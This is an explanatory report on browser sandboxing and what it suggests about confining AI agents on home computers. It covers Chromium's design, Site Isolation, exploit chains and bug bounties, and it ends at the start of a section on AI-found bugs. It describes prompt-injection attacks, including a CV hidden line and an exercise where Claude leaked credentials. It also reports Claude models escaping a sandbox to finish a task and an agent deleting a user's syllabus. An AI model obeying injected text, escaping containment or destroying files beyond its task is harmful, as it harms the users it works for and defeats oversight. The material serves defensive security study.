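# Lessons from browser sandboxing for running AI agents on consumer machines

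## What is a sandbox, and why compare an AI agent with a web page?

In computer security, a sandbox is a limit on what a program can read, change or contact. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces the limit, so it holds even if the program is written to ignore it. Web browsers are an everyday example. Most web pages include code written by a stranger, which the browser runs within moments of a click. Since 2008, browser makers have been building and repairing sandboxes to keep that code away from the rest of the computer.

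AI agents now run on the same computers as web browsers. An agent is a program in which an AI model completes a user's task by choosing and carrying out actions, such as running commands or clicking. Some software developers have suggested that browsers already contain much of what a safe agent would need. Judging that suggestion requires a basic understanding of how a computer keeps programs apart and what an agent does when given a task.

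### Processes, kernels and permissions

When a person opens a program, the operating system starts a process, which is a running copy of the program with its own memory. To reach the disk or the network, a process must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks the request against a set of permissions before carrying it out.

On desktop computers, those permissions have traditionally belonged to the user's account and not to the individual program, so a program that a user starts can normally read every file the user can. By default, a card game can open its owner's tax returns, even though it doesn't need them. Packt's *App Sandbox*, a text on Mac security, notes that an attacker who exploits a flaw in an unsandboxed program also gets the user's rights.

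A sandbox takes some of those rights away from one program while the user keeps them. According to Apple's *Protecting user data with App Sandbox*, macOS gives each sandboxed app a private folder to use freely but doesn't give it unrestricted access to the user's home folder. For example, a sandboxed card game can save its scores but can't browse the user's tax returns. Apple also bars sandboxed apps from changing other apps' settings, shutting them down, or faking the user's input in the windows that open and save files.

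Strict confinement makes most programs useless, though. An image editor, for example, has to open images. The Eclectic Light Company's *sandboxes* (2026), an explainer for Mac users, describes an imaginary image editor whose developer adds exceptions, first for files the user picks, then for the Pictures folder, then for the camera. Every exception makes the sandbox less effective, and some real apps have so many that they seem free to do almost anything. According to the explainer, a sensible compromise is still possible for an image editor. An agent that works across a person's files and accounts needs many more exceptions.

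A virtual machine puts the boundary at a lower level. It is a simulated computer running inside the real one, with its own kernel, files and process table. The real computer, which is everything outside the sandbox, is called the host. A card game inside a virtual machine could search every folder it found without finding the tax returns, because they are stored on the host, unless someone had connected the folder containing them to the virtual machine.

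An escape happens when code confined to a sandbox has an effect outside it that the boundary should have prevented. If a user connects a folder to a virtual machine and a program inside wrecks the folder's contents, the damage is not an escape, because the user gave the virtual machine access to that folder.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of downloads and email a summary to a relative. The agent's software sends the request and a list of available tools to a model, which usually runs on the provider's servers. The tools can list a folder, read a file, move files or send email. The model can only produce text, so to act it produces a tool call, which is a structured request for one action. Here the first call would probably be to list the folder's contents.

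The software on the user's computer carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model has received. The model then uses all of that text, including the request and the result, to produce the next call. If a file has an uninformative name, the model may call a tool to read it, which adds the file's contents to the text. Further calls create subfolders and move files into them. Near the end, the model drafts the summary and calls the email tool, which sends the message from an account where the user is already logged in. The loop stops when the model produces a reply with no tool call.

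Even small jobs can take many rounds. In *the browser is the sandbox* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison shows a screenshot of Co-do, a demonstration agent that Paul Kinlan of Google built to run inside a browser. The user has asked which three files in a folder changed most recently. A collapsed line reads "Using 26 tools". Below it are a note that only a sample of the files will be checked, because there are so many, and then a table of three files as the answer. A user who skipped to the table would think the agent had checked every file.

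Co-do also displays a notice that file contents go to the user's chosen AI provider. An agent whose model runs elsewhere sends some of what it reads off the computer even when everything works as intended, and no sandbox around the tools can prevent that without also stopping the agent.

The tools of a local agent act on the user's own machine, but a product can switch from running locally to running in the cloud. Legouge (2026), in *Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC*, reported that from 6 October 2026 new tasks in Cowork, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, run in the company's cloud for Pro and Max subscribers, who can no longer run them on their own computers.

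### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Some of the files in that downloads folder came from strangers. When the agent reads one, the stranger's words enter the same stream of text as the user's request, and may include instructions for the model. Prompt injection is text that an attacker places where a model will read it, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in a web page, a file or a tool result. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate.

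David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece to warn security specialists against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. In SQL injection, an old attack on databases, someone types a database command into a form that expects a name or an address. Developers can prevent this by passing the typed text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, which includes both the user's request and the stranger's CV. Developers can train a model to favour the user's instructions or can mark which passages are data. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever be able to prevent these attacks completely.

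Test results so far fit that view. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that single attempts at prompt injection against the model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan. When attackers had 100 tries and could adapt as they went, the figure was around 5–6%. That resistance is strong for a spam filter but weak for a security boundary, since an attacker on the open internet can try as often as he likes.

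A successful injection lets the attacker use someone else's permissions, a problem security engineers called the "confused deputy" long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, a program that translates other programs into machine code, had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

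Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The compiler had both its own permissions and the user's, and it had no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Hardy proposed using a capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would write its statistics with its own token and the debugging output with a token from the user. The user could not have supplied a token for the billing file.

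The agent in the downloads folder is in a similar position. It has the user's right to read files and send email. Whoever wrote a downloaded file has neither right, but can use both through the agent if the model follows the file's text. David C calls models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that an engineer can repair a program like Tymshare's compiler, but the designer of a system that uses a model has to assume that the model will sometimes be confused and limit what it can do.

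### The case for the comparison

A browser sandbox limits what a program can do, on the assumption that the program will sometimes act for an attacker. In *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, the software engineer Sophie Alpert (2025) writes that desktop operating systems were never really designed for strong boundaries between programs. Separate user accounts would provide one, but in practice people do all their work under a single account. She sees no good way to give an agent access to everything except the password manager and the bank. She finds virtual machines and cloud computers promising, and also the browser, which already runs whole applications while keeping each site's login data away from other sites. A browser could let a user pick the sites an agent may act on and then enforce the choice. In September 2025, she was still looking forward to someone building this.

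Browsers have had some thirty years of practice at running hostile code the instant a user taps a link. Kinlan, whose notes Willison quotes, built Co-do to find out whether an agent could run inside the protections they have developed. He wants the browser's separation between web code and the computer, while Alpert wants its separation between sites. These are different mechanisms, and one could suit agents better than the other.

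Both proposals rest on a real similarity between web pages and local agents. Both run on a personal machine, close to everything its owner can access, and both constantly take in material from strangers. The W3C, which develops web standards, notes in its threat model for the web that the browser runs with privileges equivalent to the user's. The browser protects the user's files by separating the renderer, which interprets the page, from a more privileged broker, which performs approved actions for the renderer.

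In both cases, the user also can't inspect what is going on. Nobody reads a page's code before it loads. An agent's steps are easier to display, but that only helps someone who understands them. Anthropic's engineers reason that a software developer can often judge whether a command is safe, but that an office worker shouldn't be expected to.

The comparison has an important limitation, because an AI agent resembles the browser as well as the web page. Alpert's and Kinlan's proposals treat the agent like a web page, as the thing to confine. But an agent also holds the user's logins and acts in the user's name, as a browser does. The W3C's wording also suggests this similarity, since it describes a "user agent" as a web browser "or another agent acting on the user's behalf".

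### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks of agents by their source. A user may ask for something destructive, out of malice or without understanding it. The model may do damage nobody asked for. An outside attacker may use prompt injection or conventional attacks on the agent's software.

A recent case of the model's own misbehaviour involved William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that the agent deleted his current syllabus and a year of his lecture notes. He recovered the files through Dropbox. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but Anthropic warns that they are also better at finding routes to a goal that no one thought to block. It has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

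The categories can overlap. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work but contained a buried instruction to send login credentials to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker counted as an outsider in the exercise, but the prompt came from the model's legitimate user, so there was nothing suspicious for the model to detect.

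Browser designers concentrated on the outside attacker. In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (2008), Barth, Jackson and Reis described the design beneath Google Chrome and the attacker it was meant to stop. This attacker owns a web site, can get the user to visit it, and knows an unpatched flaw that lets him run any code in the browser. They priced the web site at about $5, and in an earlier study they had drawn a quarter of a million visitors for about $50. The design aimed to stop the attacker from installing lasting malware, recording what the user types into other programs, or stealing files. The sandbox was not meant to prevent phishing, in which a fake site persuades the user to hand over a password. The W3C's newer threat model also lists web sites and browser extensions as the sources of threats. Neither document lists careless users or well-meaning programs that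 make mistakes as sources.

A sandbox built against attackers also helps with the other sources of harm, because it blocks the same actions whatever the motive. Anthropic's engineers point out that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, a model or an attacker. But a sandbox does not prevent damage to things the agent is allowed to change. Baude's agent couldn't have renumbered pages it had no access to, but an agent with permission to rewrite a document can usually ruin it.

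### Why a consumer machine is a hard place to do this

In a company, administrators can restrict which folders an agent opens, and Alpert expects employers to give agents their own credentials, with fewer permissions than the employee has. At home there is no administrator, so the user would have to write the security policy and has probably never written one.

The computer's browser also stays logged in to the bank, the shops and the email account, so an agent that can operate the browser can use these accounts without a password. The email account is the worst one to lose control of, because many other services will send a password reset to it.

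People also store different kinds of files together. A single account may hold a child's school reports, an employer's contracts and family photographs, with some of each in the downloads folder. Rules that work by folder depend on somebody having already sorted the files by how much they matter, and in this case the user wanted the agent to do that sorting.

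## How does a browser contain a hostile page?

Suppose the owner of that downloads folder follows a link in a message. The page contains a picture that an attacker has built to exploit an unpatched flaw in the browser's image decoder. When the browser decodes the picture, the attacker's machine code starts running in the process that decoded it. The attacker can now change any safety rules written into that process, so the damage depends on what the operating system lets the process do.

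### One process for everything

At the start of 2008, the process that decoded the picture usually ran the rest of the browser too. Internet Explorer 7, Firefox 3 and Safari 3.1 all kept their components in a single process, as NCSA Mosaic had in 1993. Barth and colleagues note that in a typical installation of Firefox or Safari, that process had all the user's rights. The attacker could read the user's tax returns or install a program that kept running after the browser closed. On Windows Vista, Internet Explorer could run in a "protected mode" that stopped it from writing to the user's files, but it could still read them and send them to the attacker.

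Running the browser in a virtual machine would have protected the user's files, and VMware offered a version of Firefox that ran in one. But that browser couldn't read any of those files, so the user couldn't attach a photograph to an email. Barth, Jackson and Reis wanted to keep uploads and everything else that existing sites relied on, because people judge a browser by the sites it can show.

### The renderer and the broker

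Barth and colleagues' design splits the browser's work between a renderer and a broker. The renderer parses the HTML, runs the JavaScript and decodes the images. The broker stores the cookies, history and saved passwords, and handles the network, the disk and the screen. Barth and colleagues call the broker the "browser kernel", while newer documents from Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, call it the "browser process". The 2008 version had roughly one renderer per tab. Each renderer turned a web page into a picture, which the broker could display without parsing the page itself.

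This division puts the riskiest work in the process with the fewest rights. Even the icon that a site supplies for the browser's own window is decoded in a renderer. The broker downloads the file and passes it to the renderer, which returns plain pixels for the broker to copy to the screen.

The attacker in the example therefore controls only a renderer. His code can try to open the tax returns, but the operating system will block it. Every Windows process has a security token that records whose rights it has, and Windows checks this token against a file's access list before opening the file. Chromium gives the renderer a token that fails almost every such check. It also runs the renderer on a separate desktop, away from other programs' windows, and inside a job object, a Windows container that restricts its ability to start new processes and use the clipboard.

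On macOS, Chromium uses the system's built-in sandbox, which also confines apps from the Mac App Store. On Linux, it uses namespaces, which give a process a restricted view of the system, and seccomp-bpf, which filters the requests a process sends to the kernel.

The sandbox gave no protection where the operating system didn't check access or where Chromium ran code outside it. In 2008, Windows ignored the token for files on FAT32 disks, because that format has no access lists. A hijacked renderer could therefore read and change everything on the many USB sticks that used FAT32. Plug-ins such as Flash were a bigger gap, because Chromium ran them outside the sandbox with the user's full rights to keep existing sites working.

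A renderer needs some access to the outside world to show a page, so it sends requests to the broker, which limits each kind of request differently. The renderer draws the page into an off-screen image, and the broker copies that image into the part of the window reserved for pages. The broker receives key presses first and forwards them only while the user is typing into the page. It saves downloads in one designated folder and rejects certain file names that Windows treats specially. It fetches any web address for any renderer but refuses nearly all requests for files on the user's disk.

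A hijacked renderer that could upload any file could steal any file. To prevent this, the designers treat the user's choice in the file picker as permission to upload, rather than making the user confirm every upload in a dialog box. The broker displays the picker, records which file the user chose, and lets that renderer upload that file. This works rather like Hardy's capability, since choosing the file both identifies it and grants access to it. In the 2008 version, the permission applied to the whole renderer for as long as it ran, so it could cover more sites than the one the user had in mind.

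Before Chrome's first public release, its developers learned that the library Chromium used to read XML, a common data format, could let a page pull in content from addresses it had no right to read, including files on the user's disk. When they tried this against their own browser, the renderer passed the requests along without checking them. The broker blocked requests for files on the disk, which would have protected the tax returns, but it fulfilled requests for other web sites, which might have exposed the user's webmail.

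Barth and colleagues also estimated how much the design would have helped against earlier flaws. They worked out which part of Chromium would have contained each of 129 flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had fixed in the year to July 2008. Of the 54 that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38, or about 70%, would have been in the renderer. Another 11 would have been in the broker. In 8 of those 11, the browser passed poorly checked input to the operating system. A bigger sandbox would not have helped with these, because some part of the browser has to make those calls. The 70% is probably too high as a forecast, because it holds only if attackers keep looking for the same flaws after a sandbox has made them less useful.

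### The same-origin policy moves out of the renderer

An attacker who can't reach the disk may still want the bank and email accounts that the user is logged in to in other tabs. The browser keeps such sites apart with the same-origin policy. A script can normally read a page's contents only if both have the same origin, which is the scheme (such as https), host name and port of a web address. For example, a recipe site can display a picture from another site, but its scripts can't read the user's inbox.

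In 2008 the renderer enforced this rule, so an attacker who took over the renderer could ignore it. Barth and colleagues knew that an attacker who controlled one renderer could get every site's cookies and every password saved in the browser. They accepted this because the rule is complicated and existing sites depend on its details. To enforce it, the broker would have had to understand web pages, which would have required more code and left more room for mistakes.

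Ten years later, Charles Reis returned to the problem with two colleagues at Google in *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019). They argued that attackers were increasingly using renderer flaws to steal data from other sites, partly because easier targets such as Flash were disappearing. A page can embed a frame, a smaller page inside itself, from almost any other site. Browsers ran the frame in the same process as the page around it, so the attacker didn't need the user to have the email account open in a tab.

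In January 2018, researchers announced two families of processor flaws called Spectre and Meltdown. To save time, modern processors guess which instructions will come next and start on them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used memory. A program can detect these traces by timing its memory reads. Researchers showed that ordinary JavaScript could use them to read other data in the renderer's process. The attack works even on a browser with no bugs, so browser makers could not remove it just by fixing bugs in their code.

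Most browser makers first tried to make the attack's timing measurements harder. They reduced the precision of the clocks available to JavaScript, in some cases to a full millisecond, and switched off a memory-sharing feature that web applications such as AutoCAD relied on. Reis and colleagues thought this was ineffective, because an attacker can build a clock in many other ways and can amplify the signal until a coarse clock is good enough. Browser makers also changed their JavaScript compilers to block the attack, but new variants kept appearing, and some of the changes slowed certain programs by up to 15%. Site Isolation instead assumes that an attacker can read everything in their own process, and tries to keep anything worth stealing out of it.

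Chrome gives each web site its own renderer processes. If a page embeds a frame from another site, separate processes draw the page and the frame, and a third combines them, so that neither site can see what the other has drawn. Moving to this design affected almost every feature of the browser. To find a word on a page, for example, the broker now has to collect results from several processes without revealing to one site whether the word appears in another. The project took five years and involved around 350 contributors.

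A "site" here is slightly broader than an origin. It is the scheme plus the registered domain name, so a company's shop and customer forum can count as one site even if their host names differ. Up to 13.4% of page loads used an old feature that lets a page change its origin while it is running, and strict separation by origin would have broken some of those pages.

Putting sites in separate processes would achieve little if a hostile page could load another site's data into its own process. The web lets pages include images and scripts from anywhere, so a page can request somebody's inbox as if it were an image. The inbox wouldn't display, but its text would already be in the attacker's process. Chrome therefore uses Cross-Origin Read Blocking, which inspects responses before they reach the renderer and blocks web pages and common data files from other sites, but still lets pictures through.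 Since many sites label their files wrongly, Chrome also checks how a file begins. Relying on the labels alone would have blocked 20% of responses, including many that pages needed, while the combined check blocks less than 1%.

A hijacked renderer can also send the broker false requests, such as one for the bank's cookies. The broker checks each request against its own record of which site each renderer belongs to. A working renderer never requests another site's cookies, so the broker can treat such a request as a sign of an attack and shut the renderer down.

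Reis and colleagues measured the overhead of Site Isolation on real computers. For two weeks in October 2018, they compared Chrome users on Windows who had it with an equally large group who didn't. The median number of renderer processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but each process was smaller, so total memory use rose by only 9–13%. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to begin appearing. The slowdown was greater when users pressed the back button, because cached pages load so quickly that the time to start a process is noticeable. At the faster end of the range, the delay grew from 177 to 227 milliseconds. The overhead also depends heavily on the page. In a laboratory test with a single tab, one site that needed ten processes used 89% more memory.

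In the six months before Site Isolation launched, Chrome received nine reports of flaws that let one site read another's data. In the six months after, it received two, and Site Isolation protected users against both. These are small numbers, and the researchers expected attackers to turn to other kinds of flaws.

According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Site Isolation launched for all sites on desktop computers in Chrome 67. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* reports that Chrome on Android isolates only some sites, mainly those where people log in, and none on devices with less than 2 GB of memory. Chrome on the iPhone uses Apple's WebKit engine, which doesn't support Site Isolation. In 2025, Chrome Security announced strict isolation on Android for people who turn on the system's Advanced Protection Mode.

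Firefox took longer to make the change. It had shared up to eight processes among all the sites a user had open. The Hacker News (2021) reported that Mozilla started work on Project Fission, its own version of Site Isolation, in April 2018 and began rolling it out three years later.

### Smaller walls inside the renderer

With Site Isolation, an attacker whose picture exploits the image decoder gains control of a process that contains his own page and not much else. Browser makers would like to confine the decoder more tightly, but they can't give every component its own process. Chromium's engineers complained that starting a new process to handle untrustworthy data sometimes already took too many resources.

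RLBox, which Narayan and colleagues described in 2020, lets Firefox confine a single library inside the renderer. Firefox's developers compile the library through WebAssembly, a format that restricts code to its own region of memory. A hijacked decoder could still return a false image size and cause an error in the code that uses it. RLBox therefore marks every value from the library as tainted, and the compiler rejects code that uses a tainted value without checking it. In tests with image, audio and video decoders, Narayan and colleagues found only a minor effect on page loading. Mozilla has since used RLBox in Firefox for libraries that handle fonts, spelling and audio.

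V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, is harder to contain. According to V8's developers, every Chrome exploit caught in real use from 2021 to 2023 started by corrupting a renderer's memory, and 60% of them did so through V8. Rewriting V8 in a safer language would not fix this, because V8's compilers turn JavaScript into machine code while a page is running. If a compiler wrongly removes a safety check as unnecessary, the machine code can corrupt memory, whatever language the compiler is written in.

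The V8 sandbox assumes that such mistakes will continue. It reserves a large range of memory addresses, currently one terabyte, for the objects that JavaScript works with. Normally, an object can contain a pointer, the address of another place in memory, and an attacker who changes the pointer can reach anything in the process. Inside the sandbox, V8 replaces the pointer with a distance from the start of the reserved range, stored as a number with too few digits to reach past the end. If an object needs something outside the range, V8 gives it the number of an entry in a protected table. An attacker who corrupts an object then needs a second flaw to get out of the sandbox. On standard benchmarks, these changes slow V8 by about 1% or less.

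The V8 sandbox was unfinished when Google added it to Chrome's bug-bounty programme in April 2024, and V8's developers compared it to a beta release. The current V8 documentation assumes that an attacker can read memory outside the sandbox, for example with a Spectre-like attack, so the sandbox is still designed only to stop an attacker from corrupting that memory. Other sites' secrets therefore have to be kept in another process.

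V8's developers can test the sandbox without first finding a flaw in V8. A special build lets them corrupt anything inside the sandbox and then check whether the damage spreads outside it. A conference talk, *The V8 Sandbox* (2026), describes this as a shift in the security goal "from compiler correctness to runtime containment".

### The Rule of 2

Chromium's engineers also have a rule for deciding when a new component needs a sandbox. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* allows a component to have no more than two of these properties:

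- It handles untrustworthy input.
- Its authors wrote it in a memory-unsafe language.
- It runs with high privilege.

Chrome's security team generally won't approve a new feature that combines untrusted input, a memory-unsafe language and high privilege. C and C++ are memory-unsafe, which means a programming mistake can let a program overwrite memory it should never touch. High privilege includes running with the user's own rights, as the broker does. An image decoder written in C++ can therefore handle pictures from the web only if it runs in a sandbox. To run it in the broker, engineers would have to rewrite it in a safer language, such as Rust, or accept pictures only from a source whose identity they can verify cryptographically, such as Google itself.

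Some old code still breaks the rule. On Windows, the process that handles Chrome's network traffic is written in C++, receives untrusted data, and runs without a sandbox by default. Bawa (2026), in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, reported that engineers were still experimenting with sandboxing it. They had also begun a Rust rewrite of the part of the broker that checks which site's data a renderer may have.

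The rule is mainly about memory errors, which had caused nearly all of Chromium's worst bugs. As of March 2019, only about 5 of 130 public bugs rated critical were not obviously memory errors. The rule would not have saved the billing records at Tymshare, because a compiler written in Rust would have overwritten them too.

Willison (2025) dates the rule to 2019 and says it resembles his own warning about the "lethal trifecta", an agent that combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. His warning applies even when the agent's software has no memory errors.

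### Updates as part of the defence

Browser makers expect to find flaws in all these defences, including the oldest. In early 2026, Google used an AI system to search Chrome's code and found that a hijacked renderer could trick the broker into reading files on the user's disk. Barth and colleagues had designed the broker to prevent this. The flaw had been there for more than 13 years, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026).

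A patch protects only the people who install it. Reis, Barth and Pizano noted in *Browser Security* that many users kept running old versions of their browsers after a patch was available. Chrome has downloaded its updates silently since 2008, so users only have to restart the browser, but people put that off too. Google can now assess and fix a flaw, then test and release the patch, in one or two days, and the wait for a restart can add significantly to the risk.

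The delay is dangerous because Chromium's code is public. An attacker can work out a flaw from its fix and attack people who don't have the fix yet. Google calls this interval the patch gap and has been trying to shorten it. Chrome moved to a new version every four weeks in 2021 and added weekly security updates in 2023 (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*). Since September 2026, it has released a new version every two weeks. Microsoft, Mozilla and Brave are adopting the faster schedule too (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Fresher features, faster fixes*). Google is also trying out two security updates a week. For people who never restart their browser, it is developing a way to replace renderers and other background processes with fixed versions while the browser stays open.

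AI tools have made containment more urgent, because they help both attackers and defenders find flaws. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. On 6 October, Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) announced fixes for another 247 in Chrome 155, four of them critical. A researcher at Anthropic had reported two of those four in the last three days of September, with help from Claude.

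### What the design takes for granted

All these defences rest on the assumption that the renderer is already hostile. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* starts with an attacker who runs his own code in the renderer and can forge its messages to the broker. Chromium's guide for engineers who review such messages tells them to assume the same. Chrome can therefore confine pages without first working out which ones are malicious. A recipe site gets the same sandbox as a criminal's site, and visitors to the recipe site don't notice the sandbox.

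A recipe site only needs to draw on part of the screen, fetch things from the web and perhaps remember a login, so Chrome can take away nearly everything else without breaking the page. Chrome can't restrict a component this way if it needs wide access to do its job. Chrome's developer tools, which programmers use to inspect pages, can read every cookie on a page and run scripts in any of its frames. Chromium's engineers decided that treating the tools as hostile would add no real protection, so they run them in a separate process and trust them. An agent that sorts a downloads folder and sends email also needs wide access, which makes it more like the developer tools than a recipe site.

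The design also depends on a narrow interface between the renderer and the broker. Messages between them have fixed types, such as an origin or a block of pixels with a given width and height. The PNG format is complicated enough to have caused many memory errors, so a sandboxed process can convert a PNG image to pixels and send only those. The broker still has to check the contents of each message, for instance that a file path doesn't lead somewhere forbidden, but many of these checks are easy. When a renderer requests cookies, the broker can look up which site the renderer belongs to, regardless of why the page requested them.

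Requests that depend on the user's wishes are harder to check. For the camera or the user's location, the browser can show a permission prompt. In other cases it treats a click as a sign of what the user wants. For example, it lets a page open a new window only after the user clicks. But a hijacked renderer can report clicks that never happened and open as many windows as the attacker likes. Chromium's engineers list the protection against this as unfinished.

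## How often do browser sandboxes fail, and what do the counts show?

An attacker who hijacks a renderer with a malicious image still can't open the user's files. The attacker needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox, and sometimes a third to take control of the operating system. Security researchers call a set of flaws used together this way an exploit chain.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that one serious flaw is usually not enough to compromise the browser. A flaw in the JavaScript compiler, for example, lets an attacker run code only in a sandboxed process that handles a single site. The operating system also places code at random addresses in memory, so the attacker has to find the code he needs before he can use it.

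Chains are expensive because every flaw has to work on the victim's machine, and a patch for any one of them can break the whole attack. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that attackers used on Android phones. It combined three flaws, one each in Chrome's renderer, the graphics library for Qualcomm's chips, and a driver. The attackers would have needed different flaws for a phone with another company's graphics chip.

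A case from Samsung phones shows how much easier an attack is without a sandbox. A service on the phones scanned the owner's pictures with a C++ library that had all of the service's rights. Attackers needed only one flaw in the library to reach every photo and video on the phone. Charrier and colleagues point out that this arrangement breaks Chromium's Rule of 2.

### Attacks that somebody caught

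Google Threat Intelligence Group, where Charrier and colleagues work, publishes a yearly review of zero-days, which it defines as flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public. It combines its own investigations with outside reports it considers reliable. Across all kinds of software, it counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 total, or at most eight flaws. Charrier and colleagues call this a historic low and contrast it with the "browser-heavy years" of 2021 and 2022. Attackers turned to operating systems, whose share rose from 33% in 2023 to 40% in 2024 and 44% in 2025.

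The group takes the decline as a sign that browser makers' defences are working, but it also thinks attackers have become better at hiding. Because the review can include only attacks that someone detected and disclosed, better hiding would lower the count even if attackers targeted browsers as often as before.

How the group sorts flaws may also explain some of the decline. One flaw from 2025 was in the part of Android that runs apps, and attackers reached it from a hijacked Chrome renderer. A count by product would presumably list it under Android, although the attack came through the browser. Charrier and colleagues found that every browser escape they analysed from 2025 relied on a component of the operating system or hardware. The browser's share could therefore fall while attackers kept using the browser to get in.

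Better defences can raise the number of zero-days counted. If a new barrier forces attackers to use three unknown flaws where one used to be enough, a single attack adds three zero-days to the count. Charrier and colleagues think this happened with phones in 2025, when several exploit chains contained three or more flaws. Researchers also recovered more chains in full that year, where earlier they had sometimes found only one flaw from a chain.

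One of the 2025 escapes was CVE-2025-2783. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.) Attackers used the flaw for espionage, and CyberMaterial (2025) reported that they targeted Russian organisations. It affected Chrome on Windows, where programs refer to open files and processes by numbers called handles. Chrome's processes send each other handles in messages, and the code for this didn't properly check certain special values. A hijacked renderer could therefore obtain a handle it shouldn't have had and use it to run code in a more privileged process.

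Limiting the renderer's own rights didn't help, because the attack used another process's rights. Barth and colleagues had seen a similar weakness in 2008, when most of the broker flaws they studied involved poorly checked input that the browser passed to the operating system. In the yearly review, CVE-2025-2783 counts as one zero-day, however many people the spies used it on.

### Flaws that browser makers publish

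Browser makers also list the security flaws they fix in each release. Google's (2026) August release notes for Chrome 152 cover 327 fixes and give details such as the severity, the cause and who reported the flaw. Two of the critical flaws were "use after free" errors, in which a program keeps using memory after giving it up. An attacker may be able to fill that memory with their own data.

Memory errors like these accounted for about 96% of Chromium's critical bugs in the 2019 count behind the Rule of 2. They made up only about 35% of zero-days across all the software in Google's review of 2025. Business products often contain simpler mistakes, such as running a command that an attacker has typed into a form, so an attacker may not need to corrupt memory.

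Chromium's share probably doesn't come from a neutral sample of its flaws. Browser makers rely heavily on fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, and they use tools that automatically report memory errors as it runs. A broker that correctly follows a badly designed rule doesn't crash, so fuzzing is much less likely to find the mistake.

Severity ratings also involve some guesswork. Mozilla rates a flaw "high" if ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page can trigger it, and "moderate" if the victim would have to take unusual and complex steps. A "low" flaw is an annoyance, such as a safe crash. Mozilla's engineers generally look at how the program crashes and assume that someone with enough effort could exploit the flaw, rather than building an attack to check. This is sensible for deciding what to fix, but it means many "high" flaws may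 be useless to an attacker.

The totals also depend on how browser makers assign CVE numbers. Firefox 150 fixed 316 flaws that Mozilla had found internally, but Mozilla grouped them under three CVE numbers. According to Mozilla, some browser makers don't assign numbers to flaws they find themselves. A month's total can also include flaws found months earlier. An outside researcher had reported one of the critical flaws in Chrome 152 on 27 March, so the August total partly reflects searches from the spring.

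### What Google pays for an escape

A third measure is how much Google pays outside researchers who report sandbox escapes through its Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program. If escapes are hard to find, Google should have to offer more for them.

In August 2024, Google raised its top Chrome bug reward to $250,000, for a memory flaw that lets an attacker run code in a process without a sandbox. SC Media reported that the maximum for running code in a sandboxed process was $55,000. Researchers could earn up to $90,000 if they could write data of their choice into an unsandboxed process without running code there.

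Google paid the top reward, $250,000, to a researcher known as Micky, who reported a sandbox escape on 22 April 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*. The flaw, which Google patched in mid-May, was in Mojo, the system Chrome's processes use to send messages to one another. SecurityWeek reported later that year that another Mojo flaw had earned $30,000.

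These rewards don't follow the severity ratings. Google paid $250,000 for Micky's flaw, which it rated "high", but only $25,000 for a "critical" flaw in Chrome 152. This is partly because the amount depends on what the researcher demonstrates, and Google pays much more for a working escape than for evidence of a memory error.

Rewards also depend on how much the buyer is willing to pay. In 2012, Google offered a base reward of $2,000, with bonuses for work such as an exploit that gets from the renderer into the browser (Chromium Blog, 2012). Chrome's defences improved a great deal over the next twelve years, but greater difficulty may not explain the whole increase in rewards. Google may also have decided that an escape would do more harm, or that researchers needed a stronger incentive to report flaws.

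Contests such as Pwn2Own also pay researchers for sandbox escapes, as do companies that supply spyware to governments. In 2025, for the first time, Google Threat Intelligence Group attributed more zero-days to spyware vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. The vendors' prices are mostly secret, so Google's rewards show only what one buyer offers. Still, Google offered the $55,000 and $250,000 rewards at the same time, and the gap between them suggests that it considers the sandbox a serious obstacle.

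Even that schedule may be out of date. By March 2026, Google had received more bug reports that year than in all of 2025. It then changed the programme to encourage reports of flaws that its own tools were missing. A researcher can now lose a reward because Google's AI system found the same flaw first, even if the flaw was hard to find.

### When AI models joined the search

According to Mozilla, open-source developers mostly knew AI-written bug reports as "unwanted slop" until a few months before its 2026 project. The reports looked plausible, but many were wrong and checking them took a long time. Mozilla's own experiments with earlier models had produced too many false alarms to be practical.

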